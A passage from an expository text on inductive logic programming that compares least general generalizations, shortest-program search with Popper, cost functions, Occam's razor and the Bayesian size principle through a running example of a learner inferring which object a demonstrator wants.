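Under θ-subsumption, the least general generalization is `target(next(Y)) :- target(X)`. This rule makes every room after room 1 a target if any room is a target. They regard `target(next(X)) :- target(X)` as a better answer, but θ-subsumption cannot produce it.

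A natural remedy is to call one rule more general than another when it logically implies the other. For rules with a single atom in the head, such as all the rules so far, the lgg may then fail to exist. Suppose the two statements to generalize are "if a room is a target, so is the room two further on" and "if a room is a target, so is the room three further on". Two rules imply both statements:

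```
target(next(X)) :- target(X).
target(next(next(Y))) :- target(X).
```

The upper rule makes every room after a known target a target. The lower rule makes every room from room 3 onwards a target if any room is a known target. Only the lower rule adds room 3 when room 5 is a known target, and only the upper rule adds room 2 when room 1 is, so neither rule implies the other. No single-headed rule that covers the examples is more specific than either. There are therefore two most specific rules, and the examples give no reason to prefer one over the other.

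Allowing "or" in the head restores a unique answer here: "if a room is a target, then either the next room is a target or every room from room 3 onwards is". This hardly helps a learner that has to decide where to go, because the rule doesn't specify which alternative holds.

When "or" is allowed, Nienhuys-Cheng and de Wolf prove that a least generalization under implication exists whenever at least one of the clauses has no function symbols such as `next` and isn't trivially true. Their algorithm shows that it is computable, but is hardly practical because it goes through $2^{2^{2l}}$ sets of clauses, where $l$ is the number of atoms the language can form. Three atoms already give about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ sets. If background knowledge can contain rules, even clauses without function symbols can lack a least generalization. The coin example avoids this problem because its background knowledge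 is a list of plain facts.

They also explain that if the learner could state anything in first-order logic, two statements would always have a least generalization, which is the two statements joined by "and". For a learner, that is just a list of its examples. The requirement to give a single rule makes the learner generalize, but it can also leave the learner with two equally cautious rules to choose between.

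### Four types of generalization problem

Cerna and Kutsia sort generalization problems by how many most specific answers they have. They use the idea of a minimal complete set, which is a set of common generalizations with two properties. Every common generalization is at least as general as some member of the set, and no member is more general than another. A class of problems can have one of four types:

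- **Unitary:** there is always exactly one most specific generalization.
- **Finitary:** there are always finitely many, and sometimes more than one.
- **Infinitary:** a minimal complete set always exists, but it is sometimes infinite.
- **Nullary:** for some problems no minimal complete set exists.

In a typical nullary problem, the learner can keep making some generalization more specific without ever reaching a most specific one, much as there is no smallest fraction above zero.

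The type depends mainly on which expressions count as equal. These are some of the results that Cerna and Kutsia collect:

| Which expressions count as equal | Type |
|---|---|
| only identical terms | unitary |
| order does not matter, grouping does not matter, or both | finitary |
| one operation has a neutral element, as in $f(x,e) = f(e,x) = x$ | finitary |
| two or more operations have neutral elements | nullary |
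| repetition does not matter, as in $h(x,x) = x$ | infinitary |
| clauses, compared by θ-subsumption | unitary |
| expressions that define functions (simply typed λ-terms) | nullary |

A single simple law can make anti-unification infinitary. Suppose $h(x,x)=x$, and the terms are $h(a,b)$ and $h(b,a)$. One generalization is $h(h(x,b),h(a,y))$. With $x=a$ and $y=b$ it becomes $h(h(a,b),h(a,b))$, which equals $h(a,b)$, and with $x=b$ and $y=a$ it becomes $h(b,a)$. A second is $h(h(x,a),h(b,y))$. If $s$ and $t$ are any two such answers, $h(s,t)$ is another, so there are infinitely many. The survey also lists the type as infinitary when $h$ is associative as well, meaning that grouping doesn't matter, but that case is less certain. Cerna (2024), in *A Note On Square-free Sequences and Anti-unification Type*, argued that it is nullary, then withdrew the theorem after peer review found an error.

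Restricting the language often restores a single lgg. λ-terms have one if the generalization must keep as much of the shared outer structure as possible and may not nest one new variable inside another. In *Nominal Anti-Unification*, Baumgartner, Kutsia and colleagues (2025) study a language whose expressions can bind names. They prove that there is no lgg in general, but exactly one if the generalization may use only a finite set of names. But there is no general test for an arbitrary structure. Antić (2024), in *Algebraic Anti-Unification*, extends the theory beyond terms and names the classification of types as its central open problem.

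### Two bags and two rules

The finitary case is the easiest to picture. Suppose a demonstrator packs two bags of fruit. The first holds two apples and a banana, $\{a,a,b\}$, and the second holds two bananas and an apple, $\{b,b,a\}$. The order and grouping of the fruit don't matter. Cerna and Kutsia give this pair, written as terms, as an example with two lggs:

- $\{x,x,y\}$, or "two of one kind and one other".
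- $\{x,a,b\}$, or "an apple, a banana and one more thing".

Both rules describe both bags, and neither is an instance of the other. (Variables may take any value, including the same one, so $\{a,a,a\}$ also counts as an instance of $\{x,x,y\}$.) A bag with two cherries and a date, $\{c,c,d\}$, fits only the first rule, while a bag with a cherry, an apple and a banana, $\{c,a,b\}$, fits only the second. A learner looking for the most specific rule that covers the first two bags still has to choose between these rules.

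The original algorithm for terms treats the bags as ordered lists, so it would return one answer, but that answer depends on the order in which someone wrote down the items. From $(a,a,b)$ and $(b,b,a)$ the algorithm gets $(x,x,y)$. If the second bag is written as $(a,b,b)$ instead, it gets $(a,x,b)$, which is the other rule. Each bag can be written in three orders, which gives nine combinations. Three lead to "two of one kind and one other" and six lead to "an apple, a banana and one more thing", even though the demonstrator did the same thing in all nine.

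Whether there is a single most specific rule also depends on the vocabulary. Cerna and Kutsia show that only $\{x,x,y\}$ remains when $a$ and $b$ are variables instead of names. A language that could join conditions with "and" would also have one most specific rule, "two of one kind and one other, including an apple and a banana", which accepts only the two bags already seen.

This is why clauses are unitary even though the order of their conditions doesn't matter. When two sets of conditions are both true of the examples, the lgg can include them all. Yernaux and Vanhoof prevent this by requiring different variables in a generalization to stand for different variables in each original. Without that requirement, a generalization of "$X$ is above 2 and $X$ is below 10" could use two variables and lose the fact that both limits apply to the same number. With it, the sets $\{f(X), g(Y), h(X,Y)\}$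 and $\{f(R), g(U), h(T,S)\}$ have two most specific generalizations, $\{f(X),g(Y)\}$ and $\{h(X,Y)\}$. Combining them would require `h` to hold of the same things as `f` and `g`, which is false in the second set. Finding the largest generalization of this kind is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every case.

These theorems are about terms and clauses, not demonstrators, but we can infer from them that several rules may satisfy the instruction "stay as close to the examples as possible". When several do, the learner needs a further preference to choose between them, which may be as accidental as the order in which someone listed the fruit. So a developer who knows that the learner always returns a most specific rule still may not know which rule it will return.

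### Coins again

The coin example has none of these complications. Its only lgg is the rule with all three conditions, which selects nothing in the test scene. The lgg contains every property that the chosen objects had in common, whether the demonstrator cared about it or not. A condition disappears only when the demonstrator chooses an object that lacks it. Walking to a silver coin on the far right removes `yellow`, and then walking to a coin in the middle of the room removes `rightmost`, which leaves the intended rule.

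Coincidences drop out of the rule sooner when the demonstrations are more varied. Suppose there are 100 irrelevant properties, and each is true of a chosen object half the time, independently of the others. On average, $100/2^m$ of them survive $m$ demonstrations, which is about 12 after three and 0.1 after ten. Muggleton and colleagues saw a similar pattern in drug-design and toxicity data. A rule built from one example covered almost nothing except that example. As they used more examples, up to five, the rules generally shrank exponentially and their coverage of the positive examples grew exponentially, at rates that varied with the dataset. In the coin scenes, though, both coincidences are the same every time, so repeating the scenes wouldn't remove them.

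Computing the lgg doesn't require the negative examples, but they provide a check on it. If the lgg covers a negative example, so does every more general rule, so no rule in the language fits all the examples.

Systems built on the lgg do not necessarily return it. Golem, for example, generalizes further by dropping conditions that are not needed to exclude the negative examples. In the coin scenes, it could drop any two of the three conditions without covering an ignored object, leaving `coin`, `yellow` or `rightmost`. The search starts from the most specific rule in the version space but can still end with the rule that leads to the gem. Cropper and Dumančić report that bottom-up learners tend to produce unnecessarily long rules, which is a practical reason to shorten them.

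### Is it safer to do nothing?

The argument for the most specific rule is that it never selects an object the intended rule would reject, provided that the intended rule is a conjunction the learner can express and every positive example is correct. Under these conditions, the intended rule covers all the examples, so it is one of their common generalizations, and the lgg is at least as specific as any of these. The lgg's only errors are therefore omissions, such as the missed coin in the test scene. Omissions are also easy to notice because the learner stands still, whereas an agent that walks to the wrong object may look competent until someone checks what it has fetched.

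The guarantee fails if either assumption is false. If the demonstrator slips once and walks to an object that isn't a coin, isn't yellow and isn't on the right, the lgg loses all three conditions and selects everything. The second assumption is false when the demonstrator wants "coins or gems", which the learner's conjunctions cannot express. Suppose the demonstrator chooses a yellow coin on the right in one scene and a red gem on the right in another. The lgg is then `target(X) :- rightmost(X)`, and the learner will walk past a coin to reach a lamp on the far right.

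Background knowledge could repair the second problem by stating that coins and gems are both treasure, in which case the relative lgg would include `treasure(X)`. Or the learner could divide the positive examples into groups and compute a separate lgg for each, an option that Nienhuys-Cheng and de Wolf mention. But then a person or some further preference has to determine how to divide them.

Even when the guarantee holds, an omission can be the worse error. Suppose a learner watches an operator shut down a machine in three emergencies. Each time there is smoke, the temperature is high, and it happens to be night. The most specific rule shuts the machine down only when all three conditions are true. When a fire starts at noon, the learner leaves the machine running, which causes harm. A learner with the spurious rule "shut down when it is hot" would have stopped the machine, though it would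 also have stopped it unnecessarily at times in summer.

The argument reverses for prohibitions, because whatever a prohibition leaves out is allowed. The highway rules that Sharifi and Fallah taught their system include one for when a move to the right-hand lane is unsafe. Suppose that every positive example of an unsafe move happened to involve a truck in that lane. The most specific rule would forbid the move only when there is a truck, so the car could pull into the path of a motorcycle. The rule still never forbids a move that the intended rule allows, but the error that causes accidents is allowing a move that the intended rule forbids.

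A designer can sometimes avoid this by having the system learn which moves are safe and forbidding all others. The most specific rule then allows only moves that resemble the demonstrated ones in every respect the language can express. Whether that is safer depends on what the car does when no move qualifies. Staying in its lane behind slow traffic makes the passengers late, but if the lane is blocked in the rain and every demonstration of a safe move took place in dry weather, the rule may forbid the car to change lanes.

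## Preferring the shortest rule

An lgg keeps every condition that the examples allow, including the coincidences. The opposite preference is to return the shortest rule that fits the examples. ILP researchers usually measure length in literals, which for the rules here means counting the atoms, including the head. So `target(X) :- coin(X)` has length two, and the rule with all three conditions has length four.

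### How Popper finds a shortest program

Cropper and Morel (2020), in *Learning programs by learning from failures*, introduced Popper, the ILP system that Borys and Stepanova used for their block towers. Popper proposes programs (sets of rules) from smallest to largest, and each time one fails, it rules out others that must fail for the same reason.

Their example is a program that finds the last letter of a word. The positive examples are `a` for "laura" and `e` for "penelope". The negative examples are `m` for "emma" and `e` for "james". The search goes like this:

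1. Popper tries "take the first letter", which covers neither positive example. No specialisation of this rule can cover them either, so Popper discards them all.
2. It tries "take the second letter". This covers both positive examples, because the second and last letters of "laura" happen to be the same, and so do those of "penelope". But it also covers the negative example from "emma". Every generalisation, including any program that adds further rules to this one, would cover it too, so Popper discards them all.
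3. It tries "reverse the word and take the first letter", which fits, and returns it.

Without "emma", the second-letter rule would have fitted too, and it is exactly as long as the correct one.

Popper only discards programs that cannot fit the examples, so it never discards the answer. It needs to discard a great many, since the language in one of Cropper and Morel's experiments allowed about $10^{16}$ rules. Short programs rule out more than long ones, so trying them first speeds up the search. *Learning logic programs by explaining their failures* (2021) gives this as part of the reason why Popper searches in order of size.

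Hocquette and Cropper (2026), in *An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming*, describe the current version, which has four stages:

- **Generate:** propose a program of the smallest size not yet exhausted.
- **Test:** run it on the examples.
- **Combine:** save the program if it covers at least one positive example and no negative ones, then look for the smallest union of saved programs that covers every positive example.
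- **Constrain:** use the test result to rule out other programs.

The combine stage builds long programs out of short ones. If a demonstrator collects coins and gems, Popper can find `target(X) :- coin(X)` and `target(X) :- gem(X)` separately and then join them. Once it has a program that fits the demonstrations, it looks only for smaller ones, and it stops when none remain. The program it returns is provably the shortest that fits, within the language and size limit that the user has set.

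Researchers call a learner like this optimal, meaning it always returns a hypothesis with the lowest possible cost. Most older ILP systems are not optimal. Aleph, for example, builds its answer one rule at a time and uses the cost function to pick each rule. If it returns a long program, the reason may be the cost function or a search that missed a shorter program. With an optimal learner, a researcher can change only the cost function and attribute any difference in the results to the new preference, except when several hypotheses tie for the lowest cost.

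### Three rules of the same length

The coin example is such a tie. Seven conjunctions fit the three scenes, and the preference for short rules eliminates the four that have more than one condition. That leaves `coin`, `yellow` and `rightmost`, with two literals each. Popper would propose one of them, find that it fits, search for a shorter rule without success, and stop without trying the other two. The rule it returns depends on the order in which it generates programs, which is unrelated to what the demonstrator wanted.

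Two of the three remaining rules lead to the coin in the test scene and one leads to the gem. Unlike the lgg, none of them leaves the learner standing still. The shortest rule is therefore more likely to be useful than the most specific one, but it can make a capable agent pursue the wrong goal.

In other cases length does choose, and chooses wrongly. Take again the demonstrator who wants coins or gems and always finds them on the far right. The intended program needs two rules and four literals, while `rightmost` needs only two literals. A shortest-program learner will always return the spurious rule here, however many such scenes it sees. (The lengths also depend on the predicates supplied, since a learner with `round` and `metal` but no `coin` would need three literals to describe a coin.)

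### Counting errors and length together

Popper as Cropper and Morel first described it could not handle noise, so a single mistake by the demonstrator could leave it without an answer. A common remedy is to let the learner leave some examples unexplained and charge it for each one. This follows the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which favours the hypothesis that, together with its exceptions, takes the least space to write down. Hocquette and Cropper use a simple version:

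$$\text{cost}(h) = \text{false positives} + \text{false negatives} + \text{size}(h).$$

A false positive is a negative example that the hypothesis covers, and a false negative is a positive example that it misses. The empty hypothesis, which contains no rules and selects nothing, has size 0 and misses every positive example. In the coin scenes the costs are:

| Demonstrations | Empty hypothesis | Any one-condition rule | All three conditions |
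|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

After one demonstration, the cheapest option is to learn nothing and treat the walk to the coin as an exception. After two there is a tie, and after three a rule wins. Which of the one-condition rules wins is still open, because they all cost the same. In general, a rule is worth having only if the positive examples it covers, minus the negative ones, outnumber its literals. (Without the negative examples, the rule `target(X).`, which selects everything, would make no errors and cost only 1.)

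When learning starts depends on the convention that one error counts as much as one literal. Hocquette and Cropper acknowledge that other encodings are possible. In *HyDI*, Flügel and Mossakowski (2026) use Popper to learn definitions of chemical classes, and they also try weighting false negatives or false positives three times as heavily. With the heavier weighting on false negatives, the empty hypothesis has a penalty of 3 after a single coin demonstration, so the learner immediately prefers a one-condition rule. Another option is to state in advance how much noise to expect, as *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) allows.

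Tolerating errors lets the learner keep a sensible rule when the demonstrator slips. Suppose the demonstrator performs twenty scenes and in one of them walks to the plain object, ignoring the yellow coin on the right. The lgg of all twenty choices has no conditions left. If the learner instead minimizes errors plus size, it keeps the `coin` rule, which makes two errors and has two literals, for a total of 4, while the empty hypothesis has a total of 20.

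The same tolerance can make the learner ignore the most informative demonstration, because the cost function treats a demonstration that reveals the real goal the same as a slip. Suppose the demonstrator who wants coins or gems appears in ten scenes of each, always with the chosen object on the far right. `rightmost` costs 2 and the intended program costs 4. Then the demonstrator walks to a coin on the left and ignores a lamp on the far right. `rightmost` gets both objects wrong, which raises its cost to 4 and only ties it with the intended program. The intended program has the lower cost only after a second scene of this kind.

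### Comparing seven cost functions

Until recently nobody had compared such preferences using an optimal learner. Hocquette and Cropper extended Popper to minimise seven standard cost functions. Six of them rank their criteria, so a later criterion matters only when hypotheses tie on the earlier ones. The seventh, MDL, adds its criteria together. The right-hand column shows the result of applying each function to the three coin scenes, for a learner limited to a single conjunction.

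| Cost function | What it minimises | Rules with the lowest cost in the coin scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Error | total errors | all seven that fit |
| ErrorSize | total errors, then size | `coin`, `yellow`, `rightmost` |
| FnFp | false negatives, then false positives | all seven that fit |
| FnFpSize | false negatives, then false positives, then size | `coin`, `yellow`, `rightmost` |
| FpFn | false positives, then false negatives | all seven that fit |
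| FpFnSize | false positives, then false negatives, then size | `coin`, `yellow`, `rightmost` |
| MDL | total errors plus size | `coin`, `yellow`, `rightmost` |

When some rule fits perfectly, it doesn't matter which kind of error a learner tries harder to avoid. Only the learner's preference about rule size narrows the choice, and here that preference never leaves just one rule.

The study covered more than 1,000 tasks in 25 domains, including drug design, chess endgames, string editing, the rules of games and visual puzzles. Hocquette and Cropper set no time limit, so Popper could always find an optimal hypothesis, and they ran each task three times. Within each task, Popper searched the same language with every cost function. They measured accuracy on held-out examples.

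No cost function was best in every domain. ErrorSize came first, or tied for first, in 15 of the 25 domains, MDL in 10 and Error in 7. But Error had the highest average accuracy at 88%, followed by ErrorSize at 87% and MDL at 83%. The four functions that rank the two kinds of error separately did significantly worse than these three.

The average hides large differences between domains. On one program-synthesis task, Error and ErrorSize scored 100% and MDL 85%, but MDL did best on the Alzheimer's drug-design tasks, with 71%. Plain accuracy can also overrate a learner that labels too many examples negative, because most of the datasets contain far more negative examples than positive ones. Hocquette and Cropper therefore also computed balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on positive examples and the accuracy on negative ones. MDL came last of the seven on this measure. It is usually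 right when it labels an example positive, but it misses many positives.

MDL's conservative bias is most harmful when data are scarce. With fewer than ten positive examples, MDL did significantly worse than the other functions, and on a task about battery faults in a satellite it learned nothing. In a dataset about a university department, ErrorSize found a hypothesis of size 5 that covered five positive examples and two negative ones. This hypothesis reduces errors by $5 - 2 = 3$ but adds 5 literals, so MDL rejected it. FnFp and FnFpSize, which prioritize covering every positive example, performed best below a hundred positive examples, while MDL was the most accurate above that number.

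Hocquette and Cropper recommend trying both Error and FnFp when there are few positive examples, and both Error and MDL when there are many. Demonstrations usually provide few, because people seldom want to perform a task a hundred times.

Error, ErrorSize and MDL also did best on noisy data. The twenty coin scenes with one slip show why the strict rankings have trouble. Every conjunction that covers a normal choice also covers the coin the demonstrator ignored by mistake, so FpFn, which puts avoiding false positives first, returns the empty hypothesis. FnFp has to cover the plain object that the demonstrator chose by mistake. If the language includes the rule with an empty body, FnFp returns that rule, which selects everything. Hocquette and Cropper observed FpFn returning the empty hypothesis in two of the noisy domains.

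Comparing each of Error, FnFp and FpFn with a version that also minimises size isolates the effect of length. The preference for short programs made a statistically significant difference on synthetic data but not on real-world data. Added to Error, it lowered the score by 4 percentage points on the Alzheimer's tasks and raised it by 1 on Zendo, a game in which players guess a secret rule about arrangements of pieces. Added to FnFp, it lowered the score by 8 points on a set of facts about sports teams and raised it by 3 on string editing, where short programs tend to be recursive and so work on inputs of any length. In many domains it changed nothing, because the longer programs differed only in having redundant conditions.

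Hocquette and Cropper suggest that preferring short programs works well on synthetic tasks because the people who designed the tasks had simple rules in mind. Nobody chose a simple rule for which molecules cause cancer in rodents. If so, demonstrations may be closer to the synthetic tasks, since a demonstrator who is after coins also has a simple rule in mind. But preferring short rules doesn't help much if a spurious rule is as short as the intended one.

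### What Occam's razor can justify

The usual defence of short hypotheses is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler explanation. In 1987 Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth gave this principle a mathematical form that textbooks still repeat.

Suppose that the examples are independent random draws from some source, and call a rule bad if it misclassifies more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of what that source produces. A given bad rule fits one random example with probability less than $1-\varepsilon$, and so fits all $m$ examples with probability less than $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. If the learner chooses from a set $H$ of rules, the probability that any bad rule in $H$ fits all the examples is less than

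$$|H|(1-\varepsilon)^m \le |H|\,e^{-\varepsilon m}.$$

This is at most $\delta$ as long as

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{|H|}{\delta}.$$

If the learner has that many examples and returns any rule in $H$ that fits them, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the rule will be right on at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of new examples from the same source. For 90% accuracy with 95% confidence, 51 examples are enough when $H$ is the eight conjunctions of three properties, and 86 are enough when $H$ is all 256 rules about three properties.

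A rule's length matters because there are few short rules. Fewer than $2^{L+1}$ rules can be written in at most $L$ bits, so a learner that finds a rule of that length that fits its data needs a number of examples roughly proportional to $L$. The textbook chapter *Occam's Razor* concludes that, under appropriate conditions, any algorithm that always finds a succinct hypothesis consistent with its data will also predict well. It calls this a formal justification of the principle, "albeit in a restricted setting".

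But the proof uses only the number of rules in $H$, not their length. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* illustrates this by numbering every program and letting a learner with $n$ examples use only programs whose number is a prime up to $n$. There are about $n/\log n$ of these, so the same argument guarantees accuracy when $n$ is large, even though most of the programs are very long. In *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, Herrmann proves a similar theorem that would, by the same reasoning, justify preferring complex hypotheses to simple ones. The guarantee holds because the learner committed to a small set of rules before it saw the data, and although short rules are a convenient choice, any other small set would also work.

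Hocquette and Cropper summarise two other critics, who looked at whether the preference works in practice. Cullen Schaffer argued in 1993 that methods for avoiding overfitting, such as keeping hypotheses simple, are a form of bias and help only where that bias suits the application. Overfitting means matching accidents of the training data so closely that predictions get worse. In 1999, Pedro Domingos separated two claims made under the name of Occam's razor. The first is that we should choose the simpler of two hypotheses that will predict equally well, because simplicity is desirable in itself. Few people dispute this. The second is that the simpler of two hypotheses with the same training error will probably predict better, which Domingos argued is false as a general rule. One experiment with decision trees found that trees slightly larger than the smallest consistent tree often predicted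 better, but a later experiment supported the preference for small trees.

The 2026 results agree with Schaffer. If shortness improved prediction in itself, it should have helped on the real-world data too.

Some philosophers still defend a version of the razor. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, argues that a learner needs a preference for simplicity for its training error to be a reliable guide to its future error, and he does not assume that the truth is simple. He treats simplicity as a property of a whole set of rules, measured by its VC dimension, the largest number of objects that the set can label in every possible way. The conjunctions of three properties have a VC dimension of 3, and the unrestricted language has a VC dimension of 8. A set of short rules can have a high VC dimension. For example, the rules based on $\sin(\alpha x)$ have only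 one adjustable number, $\alpha$, but their VC dimension is infinite. A learner can also accept a worse fit to use a simpler set, much as it can accept more errors to get a shorter program when it minimizes errors plus size.

This argument gives a reason to restrict the coin learner to conjunctions, but no reason to prefer one fitting conjunction over another. Sterkenburg notes that the basic learning rule does not specify how to break ties, since the guarantee holds however the learner breaks them.

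### Accuracy on similar data

Both the theorem and the 2026 experiments concern new examples that resemble the old ones. The theorem assumes that training and test examples come from the same source, and Hocquette and Cropper mostly split each dataset at random. Sterkenburg acknowledges that the guarantee may not hold if the source changes.

For the coin learner, this assumption rules out the whole problem. If the source produces only scenes like the first three, all seven conjunctions, including `rightmost`, are right every time. The theorem holds for all seven, but a developer who relied on it would have no warning about the walk to the gem.

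High test accuracy therefore shows only that the chosen rule agrees with the intended one on the kinds of cases in the dataset, not that the cost function selects the intended rule. To find out whether a preference for short rules favours intended goals over spurious ones, researchers would need to train on examples that fit both and test on examples that separate them, which the 2026 study was not designed to do.

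### Learning the preference from past tasks

In programming by example, a user shows a few inputs with the desired outputs and the computer writes a program that produces them. Suppose a spreadsheet user types "Smith" next to "Anna Smith". The user may want the last word or the second word, and programs for these two rules would give different results for "Mary Ann Smith". Hocquette and Cropper cite Sumit Gulwani's 2011 work on spreadsheets as an example of the common approach of choosing the shortest program that fits. Here the two programs are about equally short, so length is little help in choosing between them.

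Rishabh Singh and Gulwani (2015) instead used machine learning to rank the programs. Each program's score is a weighted sum of features of the program and the data, and training adjusts the weights so that the programs people wanted rank highest. If most users who picked out a surname wanted the last word, the ranking can favor programs that select the last word.

A ranking of this kind could break the tie between the coin rules. Suppose a household robot has learned a hundred tasks, and its owners confirmed what they meant each time. The intended rule concerned the kind of object in seventy tasks, its colour in twenty and its position in ten. A ranking based on these tasks would put `coin` ahead of `yellow` and `rightmost`. Past tasks are direct evidence of what people want. A rule's length carries no information about that, so it could never break the tie.

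A ranking learned from earlier tasks is reliable only if someone knows the intended rule for each task. If those tasks were as ambiguous as the coin scenes, the ranking may be based on spurious rules. The ranking also makes the learner more likely to infer the wrong rule when a demonstrator has unusual aims, such as being one of the few who care about position.

### Preferring programs that run cheaply

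A learner could also prefer programs that take little work to run. Cropper and Muggleton, in *Learning efficient logic programs*, built a system called Metaopt that does this. It starts with the smallest program that fits the examples and counts the steps of logical inference the program needs on the example that takes the most. It then looks for a program that fits and has a lower maximum, and repeats this until it can't find one. It uses size only to choose between programs that need equal work. Cropper and Muggleton prove that, with enough examples, Metaopt ends up with a program that needs the least work by this measure.

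One of the tasks is to find a repeated element in a list. The shortest program takes each element in turn and checks whether it occurs later in the list, which takes time proportional to $n^2$ for a list of length $n$. Given about six examples, Metaopt found a longer program that sorts the list and looks for equal neighbours, which takes time proportional to $n \log n$.

Cropper and Muggleton introduce the task with two examples, `r` for "program" and `i` for "induction", and describe the output as the first duplicate element in the input. The short program and the efficient program both fit these examples. But on "tomato" the short program first returns `t`, the earliest letter that occurs again, while the efficient program first returns `o`, because `o` comes before `t` in the alphabet. "Induction" also repeats `n`, but `i` comes before `n` both in the word and in the alphabet, so this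 example can't distinguish the two rules. In the experiments each list had only one repeated element, so the difference never appeared.

A task from a set of real string-editing problems shows a larger difference. The learner has to extract the name from sentences such as "My name is John." and "My name is Albert." A system that minimises program length learned to remove the first character and the full stop, then skip ahead to the next capital letter. Metaopt's program removes the first eleven characters and the full stop. It is longer, with six rules instead of three, but it takes 31 steps instead of 67 because it doesn't check each character.

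Given "Her name is Anna.", the short program returns "Anna", but the other returns the name with a stray space in front, because the opening is now twelve characters long. Given "My name is van Dyck.", the short program returns only "Dyck", while the other correctly returns "van Dyck". Neither preference leads to the intended rule in general, because neither program contains anything about names.

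Preferring faster programs is much safer when the preference only affects how the learner reaches a goal that is already settled. In another experiment, a simulated robot had to deliver letters. The system that minimises length learned a program that carries the letters one at a time, while Metaopt found an equally short program that collects them in a bag first. Both programs deliver every letter, so there is no reason to prefer the slower one.

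In the coin example, a preference for rules that need less computation would determine the learner's goal. Looking up `coin(a1)` in a list of facts takes no more work than looking up `rightmost(a1)`, so the rules tie again. But a real robot has to compute these properties from camera images. It can find the rightmost object by comparing positions, whereas recognising a coin may require running an image classifier. If the learner penalises that extra work, it will choose `rightmost`.

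## Learning from positive examples alone

Demonstrations often show only what someone chose. The negative examples in the coin scenes came from an assumption about what the demonstrator would have refused. Without negative examples, the rule `target(X).`, which counts every object as a target, makes no errors. It is also the shortest rule the learner can write, so a learner that minimises errors plus length will return it from the second demonstration on.

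Without negative examples, a learner can assume that the examples are complete, so that anything absent from them counts as negative. According to Muggleton's *Learning from Positive Data* (1996), several early ILP systems made some form of this assumption. It suits a finished list better than a few demonstrations, since every coin the demonstrator hasn't yet collected would count as something to avoid. Alternatively, a learner can return the most specific rules. Yang and Sergey prove in *Inductive Synthesis of Inductive Heap Predicates* (2025) that their algorithm finds every most specific predicate that covers all the examples, up to a size limit. In the coin scenes, the most specific rule is the lgg with its three conditions, and a learner that follows it stands still in the test scene.

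A probabilistic learner can choose a rule between these extremes. For each rule, it calculates how likely the demonstrations would be if that rule were correct.

### Why broad rules lose ground

Suppose the demonstrator picks each target at random from all the objects that the intended rule covers. If a rule $h$ covers $N$ objects, it gives each of them a probability of $1/N$. For $n$ independent picks, all of which the rule covers, the probability is

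$$P(\text{examples}\mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{N}\right)^n.$$

A rule that fails to cover one of the examples gets a probability of zero. Among the rules that cover every example, those that cover fewer cases overall make the examples more likely, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (1999).

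Imagine that there are 100 possible objects. Fifty of them are the rightmost thing in their scene, 20 are coins, and 8 are yellow coins on the far right. Each demonstration is then $50/20 = 2.5$ times as likely under `coin` as under `rightmost`, and after three demonstrations `coin` is ahead by $2.5^3$, or about 15.6 to 1. If the demonstrator cared only about position, it would be a strange coincidence that all three objects were coins. A preference for short rules could not separate these two rules at all. (How `yellow` fares depends on how many of the objects are yellow.)

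However, each demonstration is also 2.5 times as likely under the rule with all three conditions as under `coin`. The size principle alone always favours the narrowest rule available, so the learner needs something that offsets this preference.

### Muggleton's trade-off

Muggleton's method combines the size principle with a preference for simple rules. The learner starts with a prior, which is a probability for each rule before any examples arrive. The size $\mathrm{sz}(H)$ of a rule $H$ is the negative logarithm of its prior probability, so rules that seem unlikely at the start count as large. The generality $g(H)$ is the probability that a randomly chosen object falls under the rule. For rules that cover all $m$ examples, Bayes' theorem gives

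$$\ln p(H\mid E) = m\ln\frac{1}{g(H)} - \mathrm{sz}(H) + d_m,$$

where $d_m$ is the same for every such rule. The learner subtracts the size once but multiplies the reward for narrowness by the number of examples. Simplicity therefore decides the matter at first, and coverage takes over as examples accumulate.

In the coin example, suppose each extra condition adds two bits to a rule's description length, which divides its prior probability by four. The prior probability of the rule with three conditions is then 1/16 that of `coin`, and the prior probability of `target(X).`, which has no conditions, is four times that of `coin`. The table shows how probable each rule is relative to `coin`.

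| Demonstrations | `target(X).` | `coin` | `rightmost` | All three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 1 | 0.03 | 2.4 |
| 10 | almost 0 | 1 | 0.0001 | 596 |

After one demonstration, `coin` is more probable than `target(X).`, and it remains the most probable of these four rules through the third. After the fourth, the rule with three conditions is more probable. A learner that acts on the most probable of the four would walk to the coin in the test scene after two demonstrations and stand still after four. By the tenth, it would be nearly certain of a restriction the demonstrator never intended. The change can come earlier if we include rules with two conditions. If half the coins are on the far right, `coin, rightmost` covers 10 objects, so it is as probable as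 `coin` after two demonstrations and twice as probable after three.

Repeating the same scenes did not help the lgg, because it left the coincidences in place. Here repetition does harm, because more demonstrations of the same kind strengthen a spurious restriction.

The same effect can arise in robots that learn from demonstrations. In *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021) infer rules for tasks such as setting a table. A rule is a list of conditions, such as that the robot must finish a particular step or do one step before another. They assume that each condition is as likely to be true as false, so every extra condition doubles the probability of each demonstration that satisfies it. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) uses the same formula and identifies it as a case of the size principle. The inferred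 rules were more than 90% similar to the true ones in table setting and in a synthetic task. But the probability doubles even if nearly every possible demonstration satisfies the condition. If people always happen to put down the fork before the spoon, each demonstration doubles the support for a rule that requires this order. In the coin example, two extra conditions would multiply the probability by four each time, and the rule with three conditions would become as probable as `coin` after only two demonstrations.

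### What the method guarantees

Gold's theorem rules out exact identification of many classes of rules from positive examples. Muggleton asks instead for a low average error, and proves that after $m$ positive examples the expected error is at most

$$\frac{2.33 + 2\ln m}{m}.$$

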